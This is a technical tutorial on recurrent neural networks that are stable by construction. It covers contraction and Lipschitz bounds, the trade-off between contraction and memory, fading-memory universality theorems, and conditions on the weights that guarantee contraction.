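# Recurrent Networks That Are Stable by Construction: Contraction and Lipschitz Guarantees

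## What it means for a recurrent network to be contracting

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Engineers use these networks to simulate machines from recorded measurements, estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly, and compute control commands. Because the state feeds back into itself, a small error at one step can grow at every later step. Some recurrent networks have a structure that prevents this, whatever values training gives their parameters. Two copies of such a network that start in different states and receive the same inputs converge, which is called contraction. A small change in input also causes a bounded change in output, and the limit on that change is called a Lipschitz bound.

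In symbols, the network consists of a state update and a readout,

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)),$$

where $u$ is the input, $x$ the state and $y$ the output, and the weights sit inside $f$ and $g$. Run the same network twice on the same inputs, once from the state $x(0)$ and once from $z(0)$. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, call the model contracting if the two state sequences always satisfy

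$$|x(t) - z(t)| \le K \alpha^t\, |x(0) - z(0)|$$

for some $K > 0$ and some $\alpha$ that is at least 0 and strictly below 1. The number $\alpha$ is the contraction rate. The name misleads a little, since a larger rate means slower convergence: at $\alpha = 0.9$ the bound halves about every 7 steps, at $\alpha = 0.99$ about every 69. The constant $K$ is the overshoot, and it allows the distance to grow for a while before it shrinks. The same two numbers have to serve for every pair of starting states and every input sequence, including inputs that nobody tried. A property of this kind, which compares two trajectories with each other and needs no reference point, is an incremental property.

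### The metric

Overshoot shows up in very small systems. Take the linear network $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t)$ with

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

a matrix that Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, use as an example. The input cancels when one trajectory is subtracted from the other, so the difference $\Delta$ between them obeys $\Delta(t+1) = A\Delta(t)$. A difference of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$, then $(1, 0)$, then $(0.5, 0)$. It doubles once and halves ever after.

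The doubling disappears if we measure length as $\sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + 10\Delta_2^2}$, which gives the second coordinate more weight. The same sequence then has lengths of about 3.2, 2, 1 and 0.5, so it shrinks at every step. The general form of such a length is $\|\Delta\|_P = \sqrt{\Delta^\top P \Delta}$, where the metric $P$ is a positive-definite matrix (a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length). Here $P$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 10.

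For a nonlinear network the matrix $A$ gives way to the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state, which changes with the state and the input. The network is contracting if one fixed $P$ satisfies

$$J^\top P J \preceq \alpha^2 P$$

at every state and every input. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalue, so each tiny displacement comes out of the step at most $\alpha$ times as long as it went in.

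The bound on tiny displacements extends to the distance between any two states. The update $f$ maps the straight segment between them to a curve, and each small piece of the curve is at most $\alpha$ times as long as the piece of the segment it came from. The whole curve is therefore at most $\alpha$ times as long as the segment, and the straight line between its ends is no longer than the curve. Because distance is measured the same way at every step, the distance after $t$ steps is at most $\alpha^t$ times its initial value. Converting back to ordinary length introduces a constant factor, the square root of the ratio of $P$'s largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and this factor is a valid $K$. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, prove the result as the discrete-time version of a condition due to the Russian mathematician Boris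 Demidovich.

The pair $(K, \alpha)$ is not unique. For the matrix $A$ above, the metric with entries 1 and 10 gives a provable rate of about 0.81 with an overshoot of about 3.2, while the metric with entries 1 and 100 gives a rate of 0.54 with an overshoot of 10. The bound depends on both numbers, so a contraction rate quoted without its overshoot is incomplete.

It matters a great deal that all steps share one metric. Manchester and colleagues pair $A$ with its mirror image,

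$$B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have 0.5 as their largest eigenvalue, so a linear network that uses either one alone is stable. But if the input makes the network alternate between them, the difference $(0,1)$ between two states becomes $(2,0)$ under $A$ and then $(0,4)$ under $B$, so it quadruples every two steps. Each matrix shrinks distances in some metric, but no single metric works for both. Checking the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each step therefore doesn't prove that a network is stable when its Jacobian varies.

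A fixed metric is enough to establish contraction, but the metric can also change from step to step. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021), a paper on assembling stable networks from stable parts, gives the condition for a varying metric $M_t$ as $J^\top M_{t+1} J - M_t \preceq -\beta M_t$ for some positive $\beta$. Tran and colleagues show that, for a continuously differentiable $f$ and a metric that may depend on both state and time, this condition is equivalent to exponential convergence of all pairs of trajectories. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, describes the same equivalence as the core of the theory. The varying metric must stay between two positive bounds. Otherwise, a system whose state doubles at each step could satisfy the condition under a metric that shrinks the measured length of any fixed displacement fourfold at each step.

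### Rest points and bounded states

Many analyses of recurrent networks, as *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) points out, examine whether the state settles at one particular equilibrium. For linear systems, this also determines whether the system is contracting, because the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation as a trajectory of the undriven system. A nonlinear network can settle at a single equilibrium under one input and still not be contracting, as the single neuron $x(t+1) = \tanh(2x(t) + u(t))$ shows. With the input held at 3, every starting state converges to the same equilibrium, just below 1. With the input held at 0, a start at $0.01$ goes to about $0.96$ and a start at $-0.01$ goes to about $-0.96$, so the two trajectories never converge.

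The same neuron shows that bounded states don't make a network contracting. Its state always stays between $-1$ and $1$, yet a difference of 0.02 grows into a permanent difference of 1.9. Larger networks can even be chaotic. Manchester and colleagues note that this can happen in a standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations, where nearby trajectories can separate rapidly even though the states are bounded.

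A system can fail to be contracting even if all its trajectories converge to a single one. Tran and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example in which each state's distance to a moving reference point halves at every step, while the state also rotates about that point by an angle equal to its distance from it. Two states on the same ray from the reference point, at distances $M$ and $M + \pi$, start $\pi$ apart. After one step they lie on opposite sides of the point, $M + \pi/2$ apart. With $M = 100$, the gap grows from about 3 to about 102, and since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, no single $K$ works for every pair. The example requires an unbounded state space. On a closed, bounded region that no trajectory leaves, and where $f$ has a finite Lipschitz constant, exponential convergence to one trajectory does imply exponential convergence of every pair.

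Contraction also requires convergence at an exponential rate. The system $x(t+1) = x(t)/\sqrt{x(t)^2 + 1}$, also from Tran and colleagues, brings every state to zero, but too slowly to be contracting. A state that starts at 1 is still at about 0.1 after 100 steps.

Contraction alone does not keep the state bounded. In $x(t+1) = x(t)/2 - t/2 - 1$, the distance between any two trajectories halves at each step, but all trajectories tend to minus infinity because the driving term grows without limit. Under the fixed-metric condition, the state stays bounded if the inputs keep $f(0, u(t))$ bounded, and all trajectories then approach a single bounded one.

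### The Lipschitz bound

Contraction compares different starting states under the same input. The Lipschitz bound compares different inputs from the same starting state. A model satisfies the bound $\gamma$ if, for any two input sequences $u$ and $v$ with outputs $y$ and $w$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} |y(t) - w(t)|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T} |u(t) - v(t)|^2 \quad \text{for every } T.$$

Control engineers call the same quantity the incremental $\ell_2$ gain. It measures the change over the whole sequence, so the output can change a lot at one moment as long as the total change stays within the limit.

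The recurrence $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t)$, with $a$ between 0 and 1 and the state as its output, shows how the two properties differ. Two copies with the same input differ by $a^t$ times their initial difference, so the system contracts with $\alpha = a$ and $K = 1$. If the copies instead start in the same state and one has a constant offset $d$ added to its input, their outputs differ by $d$, then $d(1 + a)$, then $d(1 + a + a^2)$, approaching $d/(1-a)$. No other disturbance achieves a larger ratio of output difference to input difference, so the gain is $1/(1-a)$, which is 10 for $a = 0.9$ and 100 for $a = 0.99$. Both systems contract, but a sensor that reads 0.01 too high eventually shifts the output by 0.1 in the first and by 1 in the second.

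The readout affects the gain but not the contraction rate, so making the output a thousand times the state, rather than the state itself, raises the gain a thousandfold. A network can also have a small Lipschitz bound without contracting if its readout ignores an exploding part of its state. For example, $x(t+1) = 2x(t)$ with $y(t) = u(t)$ has a Lipschitz bound of 1 but does not contract. Contraction does still limit the gain from input to state. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the change of input, measured in the metric $P$, then a state difference obeys $\|\Delta(t+1)\|_P \le \alpha\|\Delta(t)\|_P + L|u(t) - v(t)|$, which limits this gain to $L/(1-\alpha)$, as in the scalar example. A contracting network whose update and readout respond boundedly to their arguments therefore always has *some* finite gain, but it may be far too large to be useful, so anyone who needs a particular $\gamma$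 has to impose it separately.

*Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, describes contraction as a kind of Lipschitz property of the map from initial states to solutions.

### Verifying afterwards or building it in

An engineer who wants either guarantee can train an ordinary network and then try to prove that the guarantee holds. But it may not hold. Manchester and colleagues remark that it is not uncommon for learned models with feedback to be unstable, even when the system that produced the data is stable. If the guarantee does hold, proving it may be infeasible. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a feedforward network, a result they credit to Virmaux and Scaman (2018). This means that the worst-case running time of every known algorithm becomes impractical for large networks. Verifiers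 compute upper bounds instead, but according to Bullo and colleagues, the condition used to compute the tightest known bounds does not scale beyond a few thousand neurons.

To show contraction, an engineer has to search for a metric, and a failed search is inconclusive. For example, the matrix $A$ above can stretch a difference by a factor of about 2.06 in Euclidean length, so a verifier that tries only $P = I$ rejects the system even though it contracts in another metric.

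The alternative is to restrict the model class before training so that every model in it is contracting. In the scalar example, training $a$ directly can push it above 1. A gradient step of 0.05 from $a = 0.98$ gives $a = 1.03$, and over 200 time steps that system magnifies a difference more than 300 times. If the trainable parameter is instead $\theta$, with $a = 0.95\tanh(\theta)$, every real $\theta$ gives a contracting system with a rate below 0.95, so $\theta$ can be trained without constraints.

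This is a direct parameterization, a map from unconstrained real numbers to network weights that always have the guaranteed property. Revay and colleagues ask only that the parameters range over all of $\mathbb{R}^N$. Bullo and colleagues reserve the term for maps that also reach every model satisfying the chosen condition. The stricter definition matters to a builder because a map can be safe but restrictive. For example, $0.5\tanh(\theta)$ is just as safe as $0.95\tanh(\theta)$, but it leaves out every system with a longer memory. Even a map that reaches every model satisfying the condition may not reach every contracting model, since a condition such as the fixed metric excludes some of them.

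Clipping would also keep a single number $a$ in the stable range. Matrices are harder to constrain because the stable ones do not form a convex set. The average of $A$ and $B$ has an eigenvalue of 1.25, so an optimizer that moves in a straight line from one stable setting to another can pass through unstable ones. Researchers found linear matrix inequalities (requirements that a matrix depending linearly on the unknowns be positive definite) that describe convex sets of contracting models. Training under such a constraint means repeatedly projecting the weights back into the set or adding a penalty that grows without bound at its edge. Bullo and colleagues call this prohibitive for the large models used in applications.

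A direct parameterization removes the constraint from the optimization problem, so standard training methods such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam apply unchanged. Every intermediate model also satisfies the constraint, so the engineer can stop training at any moment and keep the stability guarantee. A bad learning rate, a corrupted batch or unrepresentative data can make the model inaccurate but cannot break that guarantee.

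### Origins

The mathematics is older than its use in machine learning. Bullo and colleagues trace it to Stefan Banach's 1922 work on maps that shrink distances, and Tran and colleagues find the incremental idea in German studies of forced oscillators by Trefftz in 1926 and Reissig in the 1950s. Demidovich's condition dates from the 1960s. The modern form comes from Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, whose 1998 paper on contraction analysis drew on fluid mechanics and differential geometry and showed how the linearization along every trajectory determines the behaviour of all trajectories. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* notes that the discrete-time condition reduces to Banach's theorem when the system does not change with time and the metric is the identity.

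A related requirement arose independently in neural network research. In 2001 Herbert Jaeger proposed echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the readout. Such a network is useful only if its state eventually depends on the input history alone, not on the starting state. Jaeger called this the echo state property.

Research moved from analysing given systems to learning contracting ones in 2010, when Tobenkin and colleagues published what Manchester and colleagues describe as the first method for learning contracting nonlinear models. For about a decade, methods for recurrent networks relied on constrained optimization, and the robust versions stayed fairly small because training had to satisfy matrix inequalities at every iteration. In 2021 Revay and colleagues removed this requirement with the recurrent equilibrium network, whose direct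 parameterization guarantees both contraction and a prescribed Lipschitz bound. The parameterization also makes it easy to draw contracting networks at random, as building an echo state network requires.

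## Deciding whether the task allows old inputs to be forgotten

The inequality that makes two copies of a contracting network converge also makes any differences caused by their past inputs fade exponentially. This is harmless in a model of a heated room, where last week's heater settings hardly affect today's temperature. But it makes the network unsuitable for an alarm that must keep sounding until someone switches it off. An engineer therefore needs to know how long past inputs matter to the task before building the network.

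### The memory horizon

Feed two copies of a contracting network two input histories that differ at first and agree for the last $T$ steps. Let $D$ be the distance between the two states when the shared stretch begins. By its end, contraction has reduced that distance to at most $K\alpha^T D$. If the readout changes its output by at most $L$ times a change of state, the two outputs $y$ and $w$ satisfy

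$$|y - w| \le L K \alpha^T D.$$

Suppose the task needs the outputs to be at least $\delta$ apart. Solving for $T$ gives the longest stretch over which the network can keep that margin:

$$T \le \frac{\ln(LKD/\delta)}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

In a network of 100 tanh neurons, every coordinate of the state lies between $-1$ and 1, so $D$ is at most 20. With an overshoot of 5, a readout constant of 1 and a margin of 1, the ratio $LKD/\delta$ is at most 100.

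| Contraction rate $\alpha$ | Horizon in steps, ratio 100 | Horizon in steps, ratio 10,000 | Gain of $x(t+1) = \alpha x(t) + u(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 458 | 916 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 4,602 | 9,205 | 1,000 |

These horizons are upper bounds, and a particular network may forget much sooner. They depend only logarithmically on everything except $\alpha$, so a steeper readout extends them little. At $\alpha = 0.9$, making the readout a million times steeper adds 131 steps, and it also magnifies every disturbance of the state by the same factor.

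A long memory requires a rate close to 1. Dubinin and Effenberger (2024) similarly describe networks near the transition from stability to instability as having a long fading memory. With a ratio of 100, a horizon of 1,000 steps requires $\alpha$ of at least 0.9954. At that value, the scalar recurrence in the table has a gain of about 218.

A prescribed Lipschitz bound also limits memory, whatever the contraction rate. If two input sequences differ by $d$ at a single step, a bound of $\gamma$ means that the squared output differences sum to at most $\gamma^2 d^2$. The outputs can therefore differ by $\delta$ or more at no more than $(\gamma d/\delta)^2$ steps. With $\gamma = 10$ and $d = \delta = 1$, a single event can change the output by 1 or more at no more than 100 steps in total.

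### Latches, parity and counters

A one-bit latch outputs 1 after a set pulse and 0 after a reset pulse, and holds its output when no pulse arrives. If one copy of a contracting network receives a set pulse, another receives a reset pulse, and neither receives any pulses after that, the correct outputs stay 1 apart forever, but the bound above falls to zero. The latch also needs two equilibria under a constant input, and a contracting network has at most one.

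*Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for a very simple language, the strings that consist of one *a* followed by any number of *b*'s. The language contains the string of an *a* followed by $T-1$ *b*'s, but not the string of $T$ *b*'s. After the first letter, both strings apply the same contracting map at every step, which takes every state towards one fixed point. A continuous readout has nearly the same value everywhere close to that point, so for large enough $T$ the two outputs differ by less than 1, whereas a correct recogniser would output 1 for the first string and 0 for the second.

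The proof requires a continuous readout, and its conclusion can fail with a hard threshold. An example is the system $x(t+1) = \mathrm{clip}(0.9x(t) + 2u(t))$, where clip limits values to between $-1$ and 1. This system contracts with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $K = 1$. From any state, a set pulse $u = 1$ moves $x$ to 1 and a reset pulse $u = -1$ moves it to $-1$. Between pulses the state decays but keeps its sign, so in exact arithmetic the sign of $x$ is a perfect latch. But if the input has an offset of 0.001 between pulses, the state tends to 0.02 regardless of the stored value, and a stored reset is misread as a set from the 38th step on.

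Parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd, is harder still. In a latch, any pulse overwrites the stored bit, so earlier inputs stop mattering. A contracting network can still do the task if pulses always arrive within 40 steps of each other. No input makes the past irrelevant in parity, because changing one early bit flips every later answer, whatever comes in between.

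A counter has to preserve differences too. If two histories contain 12 and 17 events, their counts must still differ by 5 after any shared continuation. The contracting approximation is a leaky accumulator, $x(t+1) = \alpha x(t) + u(t)$. With $\alpha = 0.99$, its state is about 63 after 100 consecutive 1s. The state must reach 99.5 to round to the right count, which requires $\alpha = 0.9999$ and raises the gain to 10,000.

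### What a bounded length permits

All these failures occur only when sequence length is unlimited. If every sequence ends after $N$ steps, a contracting network can in principle solve any of the three tasks. The simplest construction is a shift register with $N$ cells. At every step, each cell passes its content to the next, and the newest input enters the first. The state then holds the whole sequence, and a feedforward readout can compute the stored bit, the parity or the count from it.

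A shift register with $N$ cells is contracting, because two copies with the same inputs agree exactly after $N$ steps. It contracts at any chosen rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 if the metric gives each cell $\alpha^2$ times the weight of the cell before it. The overshoot $K$ is then $\alpha^{-(N-1)}$, which is about $5 \times 10^{45}$ for 1,000 cells and $\alpha = 0.9$. In the horizon formula, this $K$ adds exactly $N-1$ steps, so a network with a small contraction rate can still have a long memory if its overshoot is enormous.

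The state also grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The Lipschitz bound has to grow too, because one changed bit can alter the parity output by 1 at all $N$ steps. The gain is therefore at least $\sqrt{N}$, or 100 for 10,000 steps. The same holds for a latch and for a counter.

Many tasks, however, have input sequences that end. Paaßen and colleagues note that a contractive network can in principle recognise any finite language. In a doctoral thesis, Kozachkov reports high performance from contraction-constrained networks on sequential CIFAR-10, an image-classification benchmark in which the network receives each image one pixel at a time over 1,024 steps. Experiments are needed to measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy on such benchmarks.

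### Definite-memory machines

The horizon argument also shows that the network approximates a definite-memory machine, one whose output depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs. If $T$ is large enough that $LK\alpha^T D$ is below some tolerance, restarting the network from any fixed state in its usual range and running it on only the last $T$ inputs changes the output by less than that tolerance.

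*Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiňo, 2003) connects this to ordinary networks by showing that small weights and a squashing activation such as tanh make the state update a contraction. As Paaßen and colleagues summarise the result, a definite-memory machine can approximate any contractive recurrent system to any desired worst-case accuracy. The equivalence is approximate because some contractive systems, such as a leaky accumulator, depend slightly on every past input. The network can also be a far more compact description of the same function, since a lookup table for binary inputs and a window of 43 steps would need nearly nine trillion entries.

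Definite-memory machines are strictly weaker than finite-state machines, which move among a fixed set of states according to the current symbol. A latch and a parity checker are finite-state machines with two states each, and a network without the contraction constraint can implement both. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) analyses networks in the limit where all weights grow until each activation acts like a switch. In that limit, simple tanh networks recognise exactly the languages that finite-state machines recognise. So do gated recurrent units, in which learned gates control how much of the state to overwrite. Contraction keeps the weights small, far from that limit, so a contracting network cannot implement the latch or the parity checker.

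Many unconstrained networks can't implement a counter either, because it needs ever more distinct states as the sequence grows. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) ranks architectures by how their memory grows with sequence length. With switch-like activations, the memory of a simple tanh network or a gated recurrent unit stays constant. The memory cell of a long short-term memory network (LSTM) can add 1 at each step without squashing the total, so the network's memory grows with the logarithm of the length, which is enough for counting. Removing the contraction constraint from a tanh network is therefore not enough to make it a counter.

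Restricting the memory helps learning. Hammer and Tiňo prove that recurrent networks with a fixed contraction parameter are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable whatever the distribution of the data. This means that the error measured on a large enough sample is reliably close to the true error, and the sample size needed does not depend on the distribution. General recurrent networks with arbitrary precision and inputs lack this property. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* describes how even standard networks behave like finite-memory models before training if they start from small weights.

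### Fading memory and the universality theorems

Many physical systems do forget, and for those the news is good. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, gave the idea a precise form. Consider a map $N$ from whole input sequences to output sequences, and choose weights $w(0), w(1), \dots$ that decrease towards zero. The map has fading memory if for every input $u$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $\eta > 0$ such that

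$$\sup_{k \le 0} |u(k) - v(k)|\, w(-k) < \eta \quad \text{implies} \quad |Nu(0) - Nv(0)| < \varepsilon.$$

Two inputs can differ greatly in the distant past and still count as close, because differences there are given tiny weights. Inputs that are close in this sense must produce close current outputs.

Boyd and Chua give the peak detector, whose output is the largest input so far, as an example of a map without fading memory. It is continuous, since changing the input by at most 0.1 at every time changes the output by at most 0.1. But after a single pulse of height 1, its output goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. Any fading-memory map eventually returns to its resting value, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 either before the pulse or long after it. In a companion paper, *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (1985), Boyd and Chua judged that circuits with fading memory form a very wide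 class, but that the class excludes circuits with "truly nonlinear behavior".

Boyd and Chua prove that a polynomial in the last $M$ inputs is enough to approximate a map with fading memory. The weights make the set of all bounded past sequences compact, so for such a map an infinite past can in effect be treated as finite. A classical approximation theorem then applies to the set of pure delays. Their result gives no value for $M$, and they knew of no general procedure for finding the approximation from measurements. *The identification of nonlinear discrete-time fading-memory systems using neural network models* also reduces the problem to approximating continuous functions on compact sets, and uses perceptrons to obtain models with either finite or infinite memory.

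*Echo state networks are universal* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2018) extends the approximation to simple recurrent networks with a tanh-like state update and a linear readout. The proof starts from a different family of systems, which are linear in the state with coefficients that are polynomials in the input. Contracting systems in this family can approximate any fading-memory map. A feedforward network then imitates the update rule. Part of the proof is useful to anyone who fits a model one step at a time. If an update rule contracts by a factor $r$ per step and another rule differs from it by less than $(1-r)\varepsilon$ everywhere, their trajectories stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other for all time. At $r = 0.99$, the one-step error must therefore be 100 times smaller than the acceptable long-run error.

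This proof leaves a gap, because the imitating network need not be contracting or even have the echo state property. Gonon and Ortega (2020), in *Fading memory echo state networks are universal*, closed it with a construction that resembles the shift register. They first replace the target with a function of a finite window of inputs and approximate that function with a feedforward network. A chain of small networks then carries each input forward until the feedforward network uses it. Each link only approximates the identity, because a squashing activation cannot pass a value on unchanged. The permitted error is split equally among the window, the feedforward network and the chain. No link feeds back to an earlier one, so two copies of the network given the same inputs reach identical states after the window has passed. The whole network is contracting in a metric with geometrically decreasing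 weights, though the overshoot can again be enormous.

| Theorem | What it approximates | What does the approximating |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd and Chua | Time-invariant fading-memory maps on bounded scalar sequences | A polynomial in the last $M$ inputs |
| Grigoryeva and Ortega | Causal, time-invariant fading-memory maps on inputs in the unit ball | An echo state network with a continuous squashing activation, not necessarily with the echo state property |
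| Gonon and Ortega | Causal, time-invariant fading-memory maps with bounded inputs and outputs | An echo state network with a Lipschitz, bounded, non-constant activation, and with both the echo state and fading-memory properties |

In all three cases, the error is measured as the largest error over all permitted inputs and all times. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Grigoryeva and Ortega also stress that their theorem does not fully explain why random recurrent weights work so well in practice.

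They also do not limit the size of the network, and fading memory alone cannot do so. Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that a contracting update that keeps states bounded always gives fading memory on bounded inputs. They also prove that fading memory does not determine how fast a system forgets. For example, the map that adds up past inputs with weights $1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, \dots$ has fading memory, but its weights fall more slowly than any exponential. For inputs between $-1$ and $1$, a window of 100 steps keeps the error below 0.01, but keeping it below one millionth takes a window of about a million steps.

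Some tasks without fading memory become feasible if a low average error is good enough. Gonon and Ortega recall an earlier result that, for random inputs and error measured by an average, echo state networks can approximate all causal, time-invariant systems whose outputs satisfy an integrability condition, even those without fading memory. For example, if a latch receives a set or reset pulse with probability 0.01 at each step, the last 458 steps contain no pulse only about 1% of the time, so a window of that length gives the right bit about 99% of the time. Averaging does not help with parity, because when the bits are fair coin flips, the last $T$ of them contain no information about the parity of a longer sequence.

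### Ways around forgetting

The simplest external memory is an ordinary program that keeps the count or the alarm bit and passes it to the network as an extra input at every step. The network remains contracting, and its Lipschitz bound still holds with respect to the enlarged input. The combined system has neither property, because an error in the stored count remains until something corrects it.

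Paaßen and colleagues let the network control the memory. In their reservoir memory machine, a classifier assigns each new state an address. Address 0 has no effect. The first time any other address comes up, the machine stores its current state there, and each time that address recurs, it replaces the current state with the stored one. To recognise an *a* followed by *b*'s, the machine can store the state it reaches after the *a* and return to it after every *b*, so the trace of the *a* never fades. With a suitable reservoir and enough memory, such machines can implement any finite-state machine. But they violate the echo state property, since a machine can recall even its starting state. Training also needs examples of when to read and write. Because addresses are discrete, a tiny change of input near a boundary between them can make the machine recall a very different state, which rules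 out any useful Lipschitz bound.

Recurrent networks with larger memories can compute more. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a network of 54 fixed-precision neurons, with memory modules that grow as needed, can simulate a universal Turing machine.

**Resets** are less demanding. If an outside signal returns the state to a fixed value at the start of every batch or journey, the horizon only has to cover one episode. The network stays contracting because a simultaneous reset makes the distance between two copies zero. But the network loses all information from before the reset, and something outside it has to signal when each episode ends. If the network's own state triggers the reset, two copies can reset at different times and this argument no longer holds.

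A designer can also ask for contraction only within regions. The neuron $x(t+1) = \tanh(2x(t) + u(t))$ is not contracting overall, but it is a good latch because it contracts within two regions. As long as the input stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, a state between 0.5 and 1 remains there, and the distance between any two such states shrinks to at most 0.98 times its previous value at each step. The same holds between $-1$ and $-0.5$. The neuron therefore keeps its stored bit while removing small disturbances, and a pulse of size 3 switches it from the lower region to the upper. *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs* (Stogin, Mali and Giles, 2020) applies a similar correction to a neural stack, using a steep sigmoid after every operation to push values near 0 or 1 almost exactly to 0 or 1. It proves that the network then stays close to an ideal stack machine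 on strings of any length, provided the sigmoid is steep enough.

This gives up agreement between copies that start in different regions. If an input barely pushes one copy over the boundary and barely fails to push the other, the two stay apart forever, so no finite Lipschitz bound holds over unlimited time. Training also becomes harder. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi argued in 1994 that a network can hold a bit against noise only if its update shrinks small differences around the stored state. The gradient with respect to an early input is a product of those same shrinking factors, so it vanishes. In the neuron above, the factor is about 0.17 at rest, so after ten steps the gradient is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ of its original size.

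Allowing a rate of 1 or more makes parity easy. The state starts at $x = 1$ and is multiplied by $-1$ whenever a 1 arrives. Distances between states never change, so old inputs don't fade, but neither do errors. An exact accumulator, $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$, turns a constant input offset of 0.001 into an error of 1 after 1,000 steps, and its gain is infinite. A rate slightly above 1 still limits how far two copies can separate on a short sequence, but at 1.01 the limit after 1,000 steps is about 21,000 times the initial distance. Paaßen and colleagues leave open whether randomly built networks tuned to the edge of contraction can compute more than contractive ones.

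### Questions to ask about a task

- **Can two histories with the same recent inputs require different answers?** Write down the worst pair and find the longest shared stretch after which the answers still differ. If there is no longest stretch, as with a latch that may wait indefinitely, the task needs one of the workarounds above.
- **Do later measurements bring the information back?** The charge in a battery is a running sum of current, so a contracting network cannot track it indefinitely from current alone. If the voltage also depends clearly enough on the charge, recent readings may contain the answer.
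- **Can the system rest in more than one state under the same constant input?** Magnetic materials and gears with play in them can, and a contracting model will merge those states. It will also fail to oscillate on its own under a constant input.
- **Can the application tolerate the sensitivity that comes with the horizon?** Put the required $T$ and $\delta$ into the formula, compute $\alpha$, and estimate what a small constant sensor error would do to the output.
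- **Does a rare failure matter?** A network that gives the wrong alarm state after 1% of long gaps may be fine for energy forecasting and unacceptable for a safety interlock.

When nobody knows how far back the relevant inputs go, recorded data can help. The engineer fits feedforward models to windows of 50, 100, 200 and more past inputs and looks for the length at which the error on new data stops falling. If the error levels off at an acceptable value, that is evidence that the task needs only the inputs in that window. If it levels off at a high value, the cause could be noise or a dependence, such as parity, that no tested window captures. Recordings without long gaps between events also cannot show what the model would need to remember during one.

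## Writing stability as a condition on the weights

Once an engineer knows that a task allows forgetting, the next job is to find out which weights make a network contract. Take the simplest recurrent network,

$$x(t+1) = s(Wx(t) + Uu(t) + b),$$

where $s$ acts on each neuron separately and is slope-restricted, meaning that its slope always lies between 0 and 1. Both tanh and ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, v)$, have this property. Give two copies of the network the same inputs and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their states. The input and the bias cancel, and each neuron multiplies what remains by some number between 0 and 1:

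$$\Delta(t+1) = D\,W\Delta(t), \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}(d_1, \dots, d_n), \quad 0 \le d_i \le 1.$$

The slopes $d_i$ depend on the states and inputs, so they can change at every step. A test that uses only $W$ must therefore account for every possible $D$.

### Norms and rescaled coordinates

The simplest test requires the largest singular value of $W$, written $\|W\|$, to be below 1. This number is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector, and $D$ never lengthens one, so the network contracts with $\alpha = \|W\|$ and $K = 1$. John Miller and Moritz Hardt used this test in their 2018 work on stable recurrent models. It is easy to enforce by clipping singular values during training, but it rejects many networks that do contract. One of them has the weights

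$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix},$$

whose norm is 2.12. The second neuron drives the first but receives nothing back from it. An error in the second neuron can therefore grow once, on its way to the first, but it has no loop in which to keep growing.

Measuring the second coordinate in units eight times smaller, so that its numbers become eight times larger, turns the 2 into 0.25. The norm of the rescaled matrix is 0.64, and the network passes. The activation doesn't interfere, because multiplying each coordinate by its own slope and by its own scale gives the same result in either order. In general, the test asks for a diagonal matrix $Q$ with positive entries such that

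$$W^\top Q W \preceq \alpha^2 Q.$$

The metric $Q$ here has entries 1 and 64. Rescaling by 100 instead of 8 lowers the provable rate to 0.51 but raises the overshoot from 8 to 100.

### Why eigenvalues are no test

Eigenvalues don't change under rescaling, which makes them look like a natural replacement for the norm. The matrix

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{bmatrix}$$

shows why they fail. Both of its eigenvalues are zero. If every neuron had slope 1, any difference between two copies would vanish after two steps, because $W^2 = 0$. But if the second neuron is saturated, with slope 0, nothing cancels the first neuron's effect on itself and its difference doubles at each step.

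This can happen in a real network with ReLU activations and constant biases of 0 and $-100$. A copy that starts at $(0, 0)$ stays there. In a copy that starts at $(1, 0)$, the first neuron doubles at each step from 1 to 64 while the second stays at zero. The state then moves to $(128, 28)$ and then to $(200, 100)$, where it remains. The network has two equilibria under the same constant input, so it is not contracting.

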